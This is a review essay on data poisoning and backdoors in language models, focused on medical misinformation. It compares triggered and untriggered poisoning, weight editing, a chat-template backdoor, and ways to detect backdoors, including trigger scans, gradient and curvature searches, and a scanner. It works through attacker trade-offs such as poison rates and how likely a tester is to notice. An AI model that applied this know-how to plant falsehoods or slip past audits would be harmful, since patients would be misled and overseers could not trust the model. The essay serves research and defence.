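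MAUVE compares the overall character of two collections of text, and ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with the correct one. Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures can hardly distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one. That is true of the first three columns, which do not depend on whether an answer is correct. But ROUGE, which partly does, fell sharply. The clean model's perfect ROUGE score is surprising for free text, so the size of the fall may be unreliable.

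### Triggered recommendations in medical chatbots

Three other studies used a real cue in the input and a model that writes replies, but the attacker aimed to promote something. Afane and colleagues made words related to eyesight trigger a recommendation for a particular provider and a link to book an appointment. They fine-tuned seven small chatbots, the largest with about 1 billion weights, on conversations between patients and doctors. The attack succeeded between 31% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In a separate comparison of poison rates, Afane and colleagues report a highest success rate of 46% and don't explain the difference from the 100% result.

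Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, studied federated learning, in which several institutions train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages the results. Their attacker runs the server and poisons the averaged model just before release. When a patient's question ends with a request for a clinic, the poisoned model is meant to answer the question correctly and include an advertisement.

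In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 medical examples, 20 of which (10%) contained the trigger. When they used the institutions' own data, the advertisement appeared in 95% of triggered answers. With the same number of examples built from a different public medical dataset, it appeared in only 32%, so the result depended on more than the number of examples. The trigger also lowered the quality of the answers, which another language model rated out of 10. The unpoisoned model scored 7.7, and the model poisoned with the institutions' data scored 7.5 without the trigger and 6.1 with it.

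A server would not normally see the institutions' data, but in the full attack it reconstructs some of their text from the training updates they send. Zhu and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% for this attack across medical, mental health and legal questions.

A backdoored medical model might also have to maintain a claim when the patient asks about it. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) examine this in psychological counselling in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. They imagine two people contributing practice conversations to a training set, one as the client and the other as the counsellor. The two contributors can write a conversation in which an ordinary expression from the client leads the counsellor towards a treatment the attacker prefers.

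Xia and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion weights. Some backdoors affected only the reply after the trigger, while others steered the conversation over several turns, even when the client's responses varied. The poisoned replies amounted to less than 10% of the turns in the clean data. The researchers report that every version worked as intended and largely preserved normal performance.

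This is the best evidence that a trigger can control a whole medical conversation, but pushing someone toward a treatment is different from making a false claim about it. The treatment might suit some clients, and the advertised clinic might be good. Fine-tuning can make a model add a recommendation without contradicting anything it has already learned about medicine.

### Bad medical advice behind a cue

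Some researchers train models on harmful medical advice to study emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, paired such advice with a cue. He trained LoRA adapters for three open models on 1,247 examples of bad medical advice. Each prompt ended with the cue, an instruction to enclose the reply in a pair of tags, and each reply was enclosed in them. The training set contained no good advice.

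Saxena then asked each model eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 50 answers to each. GPT-4o judged which answers were both coherent and harmful.

| | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

The models gave almost no harmful answers without the cue, even though no clean examples had taught them to behave well in its absence. Their earlier chat training may have given them a default to fall back on. Adding good medical advice to the training set made little difference. With risky financial advice, however, the cue alone did not fully confine the behaviour, and 6 to 16% of answers were harmful without it. Adding some good advice reduced this to between 0 and 6%.

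None of the eight questions was medical, so these percentages don't measure how often the models give false medical answers. One sample reply told a bored user to take large amounts of stimulants, which is bad health advice, but Saxena scored answers for harm, not medical accuracy. The rate might be much higher on medicine, the subject the models were trained on. The cue was also a full instruction about format, so the tags in the model's own reply may have helped set off the behaviour. A single word in a question would not produce those tags.

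*Thought Crime: Backdoors and Emergent Misalignment in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper by Chua and colleagues, may also contain the missing test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that catalogues training sets of this kind, includes about 33,000 examples of bad medical advice from Chua and colleagues and lists them as having no trigger. The listing doesn't show whether Chua and colleagues also trained models on a version with a trigger added.

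A cue can also arise without anyone choosing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% for three of them. If the false statements in a medical training set were all about one drug, the drug's name might also become a cue. However, Dubiński and colleagues measured general misbehaviour, and the rates were low.

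### False facts through an altered chat template

The strongest result on factual accuracy comes from a backdoor that involves no training. Open models usually come with a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered this program but not the model's weights. When a user's message contained a common phrase asking for a precise answer, the template secretly added an instruction to give believable wrong answers.

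The test covered 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 general factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average. With both, average accuracy fell to 14.8%.

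The errors could be hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor", but the correct answer was "a priest". Fogel and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference, so some answers marked wrong may have been only vague or clumsy. The Qwen family still answered 25% of questions correctly, while the largest Llama model got almost none right.

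These models were following a hidden instruction in the template and had not learned to associate the phrase with a falsehood. Restoring the original template would remove the backdoor. The experiment shows that ordinary models can already invent a different, believable error for each question when told to, so an attacker who fine-tunes a model may only have to teach it when to do so.

### What this implies for free-text medical advice

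Fogel and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, that suggests how fine-tuning might make a trigger produce medical misinformation. The attack trains a model to act as though the attacker's instruction were part of the prompt whenever the trigger appears. If the same method worked with an instruction to answer medical questions wrongly, the attacker would not have to write a false answer for every drug.

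Zhu and colleagues needed only 20 examples containing the trigger to train a model to add an advertisement to medical answers, so a single fixed falsehood should be easier to teach.

A model's existing knowledge of a familiar drug could interfere with a backdoor trigger, and the experiments on clinical classifiers don't test this. Those classifiers learned their task and the backdoor in the same fine-tuning, so they had no established answer for the trigger to override. Das and colleagues did get a model, BioGPT, to recommend Mesna in place of standard treatments, but BioGPT is small and dated, and they did not try to preserve the correct answer when the trigger was absent.

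Apart from *Thought Crime*, none of these studies reports how often a trained cue produces false answers to medical questions, or how often those answers appear without the cue. They also do not show whether a falsehood taught about one drug spreads to similar drugs. Fogel and colleagues' four conditions would suit such a test if a clean and a poisoned model replaced the two templates.

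## The case that medical falsehoods need no trigger

An attacker who hides a false answer behind a trigger word still has to get that word into somebody's prompt. With untriggered poisoning, the attacker has nothing left to do after training. If a model has learned the false claim that patients should take Ostrivane on an empty stomach, it may repeat it to anyone who asks. People who consider untriggered poisoning the greater danger also have stronger medical evidence, because several research groups have made language models give wrong medical answers to ordinary questions.

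### Ordinary requests and harmful answers

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, after shortening them with GPT-4. The models had to say whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, give a diagnosis and prescribe a drug, and list the tests the patient needed. For each of these three tasks, the researchers prepared a normal answer and a harmful one for every note. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered several unnecessary scans.

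They fine-tuned eight models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-4, four versions of Llama and a Llama model specialised in medicine. One copy of each learned from the normal answers and another from the harmful ones. GPT-4o gave these recommendations on the test notes:

| Share of notes for which GPT-4o recommended | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
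| The vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| The dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Poisoning affected GPT-4o less than the other seven models on the first two tasks. Those seven recommended the vaccine for 1% to 13% of patients and the drug combination for 74% to 95%. The results were similar on patient summaries from published case reports, which the models had not been trained on.

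The poisoned models gave harmful answers without a trigger word. They received the same plain task instructions as the clean models, and gave harmful answers when asked about a vaccine, a prescription or a test. The paper's introduction can mislead a hasty reader because it describes poisoned models whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret trigger. Yang and colleagues also tested a separate attack that added a malicious instruction to an unmodified model's prompt, but the fine-tuned models never received that instruction.

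The percentages count how often a model recommended the vaccine, and a missing recommendation isn't necessarily an error. The hospital notes date from 2001 to 2012, before COVID-19 existed, and some patients may have had good reasons to avoid a vaccine. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights recommended it for only 8% of patients before any fine-tuning and for 87% after clean fine-tuning, so the clean fine-tuned model is a fairer baseline than the original. A fall from 99.5% to 20.4% on the same notes is far too large for medical judgement to explain.

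The poisoned models also had to give reasons for their answers, such as how a vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness. Yang and colleagues found that the models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

### How much poison it took, and what the exams showed

These results required a lot of poisoned data. When Yang and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples, the harmful behaviour increased with the poisoned share. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned, and for vaccines and ultrasound it kept increasing. As in the invented Ostrivane example, true and false answers compete directly when the questions are similar. A contractor who could slip only a few dozen false answers into a large set on the same subject would have much less effect than the results in the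 table above.

The researchers then gave three standard medical tests to GPT-4o models that they had fine-tuned exclusively on poisoned answers. MedQA and MedMCQA consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. The scores, with standard errors, were:

| Task and training data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, clean | 81.9% ± 1.1 | 73.6% ± 0.7 | 64.3% ± 1.5 |
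| Vaccine, poisoned | 78.9% ± 1.2 | 69.9% ± 0.7 | 62.3% ± 1.5 |
| Drugs, clean | 80.8% ± 1.1 | 73.1% ± 0.7 | 67.7% ± 1.5 |
| Drugs, poisoned | 80.2% ± 1.1 | 71.7% ± 0.7 | 61.2% ± 1.5 |
| Tests, clean | 80.2% ± 1.1 | 72.4% ± 0.7 | 61.6% ± 1.5 |
| Tests, poisoned | 81.5% ± 1.1 | 72.7% ± 0.7 | 64.3% ± 1.5 |

Yang and colleagues describe the scores as at the same level. That is slightly generous, because the vaccine model's 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA and the drug model's 6.5-point drop on PubMedQA are each at least about three times their standard error. But the three clean models differed by as much as 6.1 points on PubMedQA, so a tester who had only the poisoned model could not have recognised its score as a sign of tampering.

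Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the weights of LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3. They compared the largest absolute value in each weight matrix after training on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned data. The values grew with the poisoned share, especially in the $B$ matrices. Scaling the weights back reduced the poisoned model's success at recommending X-rays from 100% to 72%, but it helped less with other tasks. Detecting poisoning this way also requires a comparable clean adapter as a reference for judging whether the weights are unusually large.

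Rewording the prompts gave more mixed results. When GPT-4o paraphrased them before they reached the poisoned models, attack success fell by an average of 43% in GPT-4o and 17% in Llama 3.3. Part of the behaviour must have depended on the exact wording of the task, which was the same throughout training, so the instruction had become something like an accidental trigger. When the researchers also used paraphrased prompts in the poisoned training data, paraphrasing the incoming prompts lowered attack success by only 10% in GPT-4o and not at all in Llama.

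### False articles in a model's first training

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can post articles online but, unlike someone who publishes a model, cannot fill its fine-tuning set with poisoned data. The study used the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Most of the Pile's medical material comes from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical research, but a significant part comes from unvetted web pages.

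The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50,000 false medical articles about selected subjects in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They then trained models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch, one on clean text and six on text in which 0.5% or 1% of the tokens came from the false articles. Later they trained models with 4 billion weights on about 105 billion tokens with much less false text. To measure harm, clinicians reviewed hundreds of short passages about the chosen subjects without knowing which model had written each one. The prompts were ordinary openings that named a medical subject and contained no trigger.

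The models with 0.5% or 1% poison produced more misinformation about the targeted subjects and, according to TechSpot, more harmful content about other medical subjects too. The smallest dose that caused a statistically significant rise was 0.001% of the training tokens. The researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, say this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost $5 to generate. One million tokens is a little over twice the amount of poisoned text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish.

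The same passage reports a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content", which almost certainly means percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers were incorrect at this dose. A relative increase of 4.8% would have raised the rate by only about a third of a point, too little to distinguish from chance in a review of hundreds of passages. An absolute increase implies that the clean model gave harmful answers a little over 2% of the time. So the poisoning roughly tripled a low rate of harm, and more than nine in ten answers were still acceptable.

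Alber and colleagues tested their models on two general language benchmarks, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, and four medical ones: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and the clinical sections of MMLU, a broad exam. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team worked, reports that the benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. It also reports that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the poisoned models were small ones the researchers had trained themselves. Models of that size may have learned too little medicine for poisoning to noticeably lower their exam scores.

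Alber and colleagues then tried three common repairs. They began each prompt with an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, and supplied the model with the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts. They also fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with sound answers. None of the three significantly reduced the harm. The first two are weak tests because these models, unlike chatbots, had never learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied text. The models also already gave so few harmful answers that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

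A check on the model's output worked better. GPT-4 breaks each passage into claims that relate two medical terms, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. A program then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relations drawn from the medical literature, and flags the passage if a claim has no match. This screen caught 92% of harmful passages, and 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

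Those figures overstate how well the screen would perform in use, because about 70% of the test passages were harmful. Those figures and the reported overall accuracy of 78% imply that the screen also flagged more than half of the harmless passages. If it kept the same rates on a model that errs in 7% of its answers, only about one alarm in nine would be correct. One advantage of the screen over tests run before release is that it checks the answer a patient is about to receive, so it does not matter whether a trigger caused the error.

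### Changing one fact inside the model

Das and colleagues edited BioGPT's weights to replace one treatment with another. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this on a larger scale in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, using 1,025 biomedical facts and four models with 6 to 8 billion weights each. One of the models, Meditron, was built for medicine.

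Their method treats part of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads "insulin", one layer represents the subject as a list of numbers $k$, and a table of weights $W$ converts it into another list, $v = Wk$, which carries what the model associates with insulin. The attacker calculates the list $v^*$ that would make the model give the false answer, then adjusts the table slightly so that it returns $v^*$ for $k$ while its output for other subjects changes as little as possible. The edit involves about 1% of the model's weights and requires no set of poisoned examples.

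After the edits, the correct completion became less likely and the false one much more likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The falsehoods also spread into related text. After GPT-J, one of the four models, was edited to produce the false claim that the blood-pressure drug nitroprusside treats high blood sugar, it repeated the claim confidently in several other contexts. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, edited versions of Llama 3 gave a different answer from the original model 36% of the time, counting every changed answer whether or not the change was harmful.

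The models' perplexity on general text did not change, though this alone does not prove that the rest of their medical knowledge survived. Han and colleagues also asked the models unrelated questions and found that their edits disturbed the answers less than fine-tuning on the same false statements did.

This is the most precise kind of untriggered falsehood, though only someone who can alter the weights can plant it. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the model file with the original publisher's. This comparison would expose a tampered copy, but it would not help with a model legitimately fine-tuned for medicine, because that model's weights should differ from the original.

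### When wrong answers fail and wrong explanations work

Untriggered poisoning through fine-tuning data is less dependable. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, tried to make Qwen3-4B worse at questions about fever. They first mixed 125 altered exam questions that mentioned fever with 2,000 correct questions on other subjects. They changed the answer in some and replaced the diseases, symptoms or organs in others. None of the four versions lowered the model's accuracy on fever, and three raised it slightly.

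Next, they used 125 fever questions that came with a wrong answer and a short, plausible explanation of it. This time the model got worse:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on fever questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 1,300 correct examples, none on fever | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| The same, plus 125 poisoned examples | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct, 400 of them on fever | 75.4% | 80.0% |
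| 125 poisoned and 2,600 correct, none on fever | 78.7% | 80.8% |

Xie and colleagues argue that a wrong answer alone breaks only the link between one question and its answer, whereas a wrong explanation damages the reasoning the model applies to many questions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the questions also differed. The altered exam questions sometimes mentioned fever only in passing, while another language model wrote the second experiment's questions to focus on fever. Wrong answers without explanations might have done some damage if paired with those questions.

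Xie and colleagues also say that the attack works as long as the data contains no correct examples on the same subject. But in their results, with 400 correct fever examples, the model recovered only about half of the accuracy it had lost. The full loss was 8.2 points, or about 15 of the 183 fever questions in the test, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

Doubling the correct examples to 2,600 nearly erased the damage, even though none of the added examples was about fever. It took 250 poisoned examples to restore the effect. In the trigger experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, clean data made little difference. Xie and colleagues explain that an unusual trigger has no earlier meaning to override, while a falsehood about fever has to compete with everything the model has learned about medicine. The larger set also contained longer explanations, which could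 account for some of the difference. In a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the poison had no clear effect.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one conclusion about one vaccine, repeated a thousand times. Xie and colleagues instead used 125 different errors to try to make a model less accurate on a whole subject. Their model was wrong about fever more often afterward, but it did not consistently make any particular false claim. That result would be of little use to an attacker who wanted patients to hear a specific claim.

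### When the falsehood reaches summaries and decisions

Patients and doctors ask models for single facts, but they also use them to summarise records, prepare briefings and help with decisions. A falsehood may surface in that work without anyone asking about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using material from outside medicine.

Researchers trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Legal action of various kinds had been taken against 183 people, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires. Of the 36 answers, 15 presented the arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after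 training on corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 were replies to prompts that never mentioned arson.

Fewer than half of those answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a check for 183 would have missed them. When Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts to separate the number from the wording, models trained on "arrests for arson" repeated that claim in more than half of their answers, even with the correct figure of 24. Likewise, a medical model's answers to patients might not repeat a false percentage from a poisoned article but still describe a drug as dangerous.

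A second experiment, by contrast, showed that a model can state a falsehood almost every time it is asked directly but seldom act on it. The researchers trained eight models on false capitals, with 1,000 statements for each, and the models then preferred the false capital in at least 96% of direct questions. The models also played a game in which a fixed rule used their answers to seven yes-or-no questions to choose one of eight city cards. The rule chose the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, which was 2 to 14 percentage points more than after training on true statements.

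Later training on the true capitals did not always undo the damage. In one version of the experiment, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training. An auditor who gets a correct answer to "what is the dose?" may therefore learn little about how the model uses the dose elsewhere.

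The one medical test in the main study involved a false claim about the spleen. Training on it lowered the model's overall MMLU score by 8 points, but training on the true claim lowered the score almost as much, with a difference of only 0.2 points. An auditor who saw only the first result might mistake the drop for a sign of poisoning.

### Reach, control and the chance of discovery

Those who worry more about triggers reply that errors are easier to find when they appear without one. A trigger confines the false answer to a few prompts, so fewer patients see it, but testers are also less likely to find it.

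A little arithmetic makes the exchange plain. Let $f$ be the share of questions about a drug that contain whatever sets off the false answer, and $s$ the share of those questions that get it. Of $N$ patients who ask, about $Nfs$ are misinformed. A tester who asks $m$ similar questions sees at least one false answer with probability

$$1 - (1 - fs)^m.$$

With untriggered poisoning, $f$ is 1. Suppose 10,000 patients ask about Ostrivane and the model gives the false answer 60% of the time, about as often as Yang's GPT-4o prescribed the dangerous combination. The model misinforms 6,000 patients, and a tester who asks 20 questions is almost certain to notice. Now suppose the model gives the false answer only when a question contains "plimsk", which works 95% of the time but appears in one question in a thousand. The model then misinforms about ten patients, and the same tester has a 2% chance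 of seeing a false answer.

If the tests resemble real use, an attacker can't increase the attack's reach without also increasing the chance of discovery, because both depend on the same product, $fs$. The difference between triggered and untriggered poisoning is also a matter of degree. If the trigger is a common symptom or the drug's own name, $f$ approaches 1 and the backdoor becomes untriggered poisoning.

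Tests often don't resemble real use, which is the best answer to the claim that untriggered falsehoods are easy to find. General medical exams contain few questions about any one drug, so a model can be wrong about that drug nearly every time and barely lower its score. A weak effect can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. At the rates in Alber's study, a poisoned model asked 20 questions would give at least one harmful answer about three-quarters of the time, and a clean model would do so about a third of the time. A tester would need roughly 300 answers from each model to tell them apart reliably.

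A trigger would only reduce the audience for someone who wants to influence as many people as possible, such as a company promoting a drug or a campaigner against vaccines. It is more useful to an attacker who wants control. An attacker who knows the word can choose whom to mislead and when, and the false answer stays hidden during an evaluation. Without a trigger, nobody can aim or withhold the falsehood once the model is in use.

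The choice between the two attacks also depends on how much of the training data the attacker controls. If the attacker contributes only a small part, correct examples elsewhere in the data directly counteract an untriggered falsehood on the same subject. Those examples have little effect on an association with a trigger word that appears nowhere else, so a trigger is probably the easier attack on a well-covered subject. The advantage is smaller for a rare drug that no clean example mentions, where false statements alone may be enough. A model's publisher controls all of the fine-tuning data and can leave out the correct examples.

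Defenders can detect an untriggered falsehood more easily than a triggered one, provided they ask about the right subject. A hospital that asked its model a few dozen questions about each drug it prescribes would probably catch an untriggered error as frequent as those in Yang's study. The same questions would reveal a triggered error only if one of them happened to contain the trigger word.

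## The case that simple backdoors leave visible signs

An auditor may be able to detect a backdoor without testing a question that contains the trigger word. Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, which may affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects or leave a pattern in the weights themselves. Some researchers therefore think that the simple backdoors in most papers would be noticed before anyone relied on the model, and that a serious attacker would build a different kind.

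### Side effects in 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six open chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They produced about 800 backdoored models by varying the trigger, the behaviour and the share of poisoned examples. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some wrote negatively, and some labelled dangerous prompts "safe". The simplest trigger was "pls", short for "please". According to a model card hosted by FriendliAI, they chose it because it is a single token in every model family tested and looks natural in a casual message.

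In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues compared the backdoored models with controls fine-tuned on the same kind of data without the poison. Scores on three tests of reasoning and common sense barely differed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. Backdoors that switched off refusals tended to lower the score, and those that changed the tone of answers tended to raise it.

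Hughes and colleagues suggest that an unusual TruthfulQA score could warn of tampering. But an auditor can recognise a shift only by knowing what the model would have scored without the poison. The auditor they have in mind has no clean copy for comparison, so a 10-point rise would look like an improvement.

Some models also misbehaved without the trigger. The table shows how often the most effective refusal backdoor at each size answered harmful requests:

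| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 40% |

The Gemma model would probably fail an ordinary safety test, because it answered nearly half of the harmful requests without a trigger. The OLMo and 70B models would probably pass, so even these simple backdoors did not always leave visible signs.

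### Scanning the vocabulary

If the trigger is a single token, an auditor can try tokens one at a time. Hughes and colleagues added each candidate to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. They scanned 12,000 random vocabulary tokens in the July post and about 24,000 in the full paper. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor in the larger scan, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and among the top three in 17.

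The scan often failed because many unrelated tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In the Llama 3.1 8B model with a refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked first and worked on 97% of prompts, but the median for the other tokens was 53%. The trigger in a Qwen3 4B model ranked only 345th. Another version of Qwen3 4B was supposed to label dangerous prompts safe only after the trigger, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so a token's ranking first was not evidence that it was the trigger.

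*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could draw harmful replies from backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues see this as somewhat good news for auditors, because a model that misbehaves in response to almost any word is suspicious in itself. However, poor safety training could make a model just as fragile, so this behavior would justify rejecting the model but wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with it.

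The scan also used information that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and tested every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any given trigger only about one time in six. Scanning the whole vocabulary with 150 prompts per token would take nearly 23 million replies. That may be practical when each reply is a single label, but much less so when each is a paragraph of medical advice. A two-token trigger could be any of about 23 billion pairs.

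Some backdoors are triggered by a topic rather than an added word. One group of models learned to write negatively about Elon Musk when a prompt concerned him, and the most effective backdoor at each model size did so 55% to 100% of the time. Testing random tokens for a general change in tone would miss this. The medical equivalent would be false answers about a single drug, which a hospital could find by asking about each drug it uses.

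### Gradient searches and curvature

An auditor with access to the weights can use gradients to guide the search. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with a short string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them to make a chosen reply more likely. Hughes and colleagues used it to look for strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. They also tried a version that accounted for the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks whether it is about to refuse.

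Both searches found strings that defeated the models' refusals, but neither found the planted trigger. The searches were for any text that made the models comply, and many strings do. Khilar notes that gradient searches also did poorly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, where they recovered triggers about as well as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

The researchers had more success with a measure of curvature, which uses second derivatives. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal in a model with weights $\theta$ when it reads the input $x$. The method calculates

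$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x},$$

which describes how a small change in the input alters the refusal signal's sensitivity to the weights. The largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a change in the input is called $\sigma_1$. It should be large when the model is using its refusal weights in the normal way.

Hughes and colleagues suspected that a planted trigger bypasses those weights, whereas an ordinary jailbreak (text that gets around a model's safety training) leaves them in use and only weakens the result. If so, $\sigma_1$ should fall much further after the trigger. For a candidate $c$, the full paper compares the value with the candidate in the prompt to the value without it:

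$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

A candidate with a low ratio and a high success rate is probably the planted trigger. Combining the two kinds of evidence recovered the trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison is a little unfair, since the gradient searches had to assemble the trigger from scratch while the curvature method only had to pick it from a list. In the full paper, filtering by $\rho$ removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its methods section and 0.80 in its results, so it isn't clear that the researchers fixed it before seeing the data.

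### Whether an auditor must know what to look for

All of these searches start from a known behaviour, such as answering harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues argue that this can't be avoided, because countless cues already change what ordinary models do. A prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish, and inside the model this may work much like a backdoor. It is harmless only because users want it. An auditor who searched for every cue that changes a model's behaviour would therefore find many harmless ones.

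Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work that challenges this claim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the company's scanner can be run without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Because models tend to memorise their training data, the scanner draws text from the suspect model, looks for strings that keep recurring, and tests whether they affect the model as a trigger would. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a trigger causes the model's attention to concentrate on it in isolation from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random.

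Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. It had more difficulty with six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, where the output varied from prompt to prompt. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

The scanner relies on the same trigger text recurring across the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short passages drawn from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have triggered it. The researchers used a single sampling setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner tries 510, so this was not a test of the full method. The result still suggests that the scanner would struggle with a trigger that has no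 fixed wording. A single repeated word like "plimsk" is much closer to what the scanner was built to find.

A backdoor that produces a medical falsehood might not show a fall in randomness. That sign is easy to see when a trigger turns open-ended writing into one fixed reply. In the Ostrivane example, the model gives "with food" a 99% probability without the trigger and "on an empty stomach" a 99% probability with it. The trigger makes the answer wrong but no less random, so the scanner would have to rely on memorised text and attention.

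An auditor may also be able to catch a backdoor as it activates, without finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers, trained on data that did not include the trigger, used a backdoored model's internal activity to predict with high accuracy that it was about to misbehave. According to the same review, the result may not carry over to other model families.

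### Checking a downloaded adapter

Someone who downloads a LoRA adapter has its weights and knows its stated purpose, but usually has no record of how it was trained. Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined what such a person could detect. His adapters turned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 into a filter for prompt injections, messages meant to take control of another model. The trigger, a citation of a particular section of the internet standard RFC 8472, made the filter label these messages harmless.

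When Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked on every test message. Accuracy without the trigger was 95.7%, the same as for a clean adapter. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached a 96% success rate with about 15 poisoned examples, which supports the view that larger models can be easier to poison.

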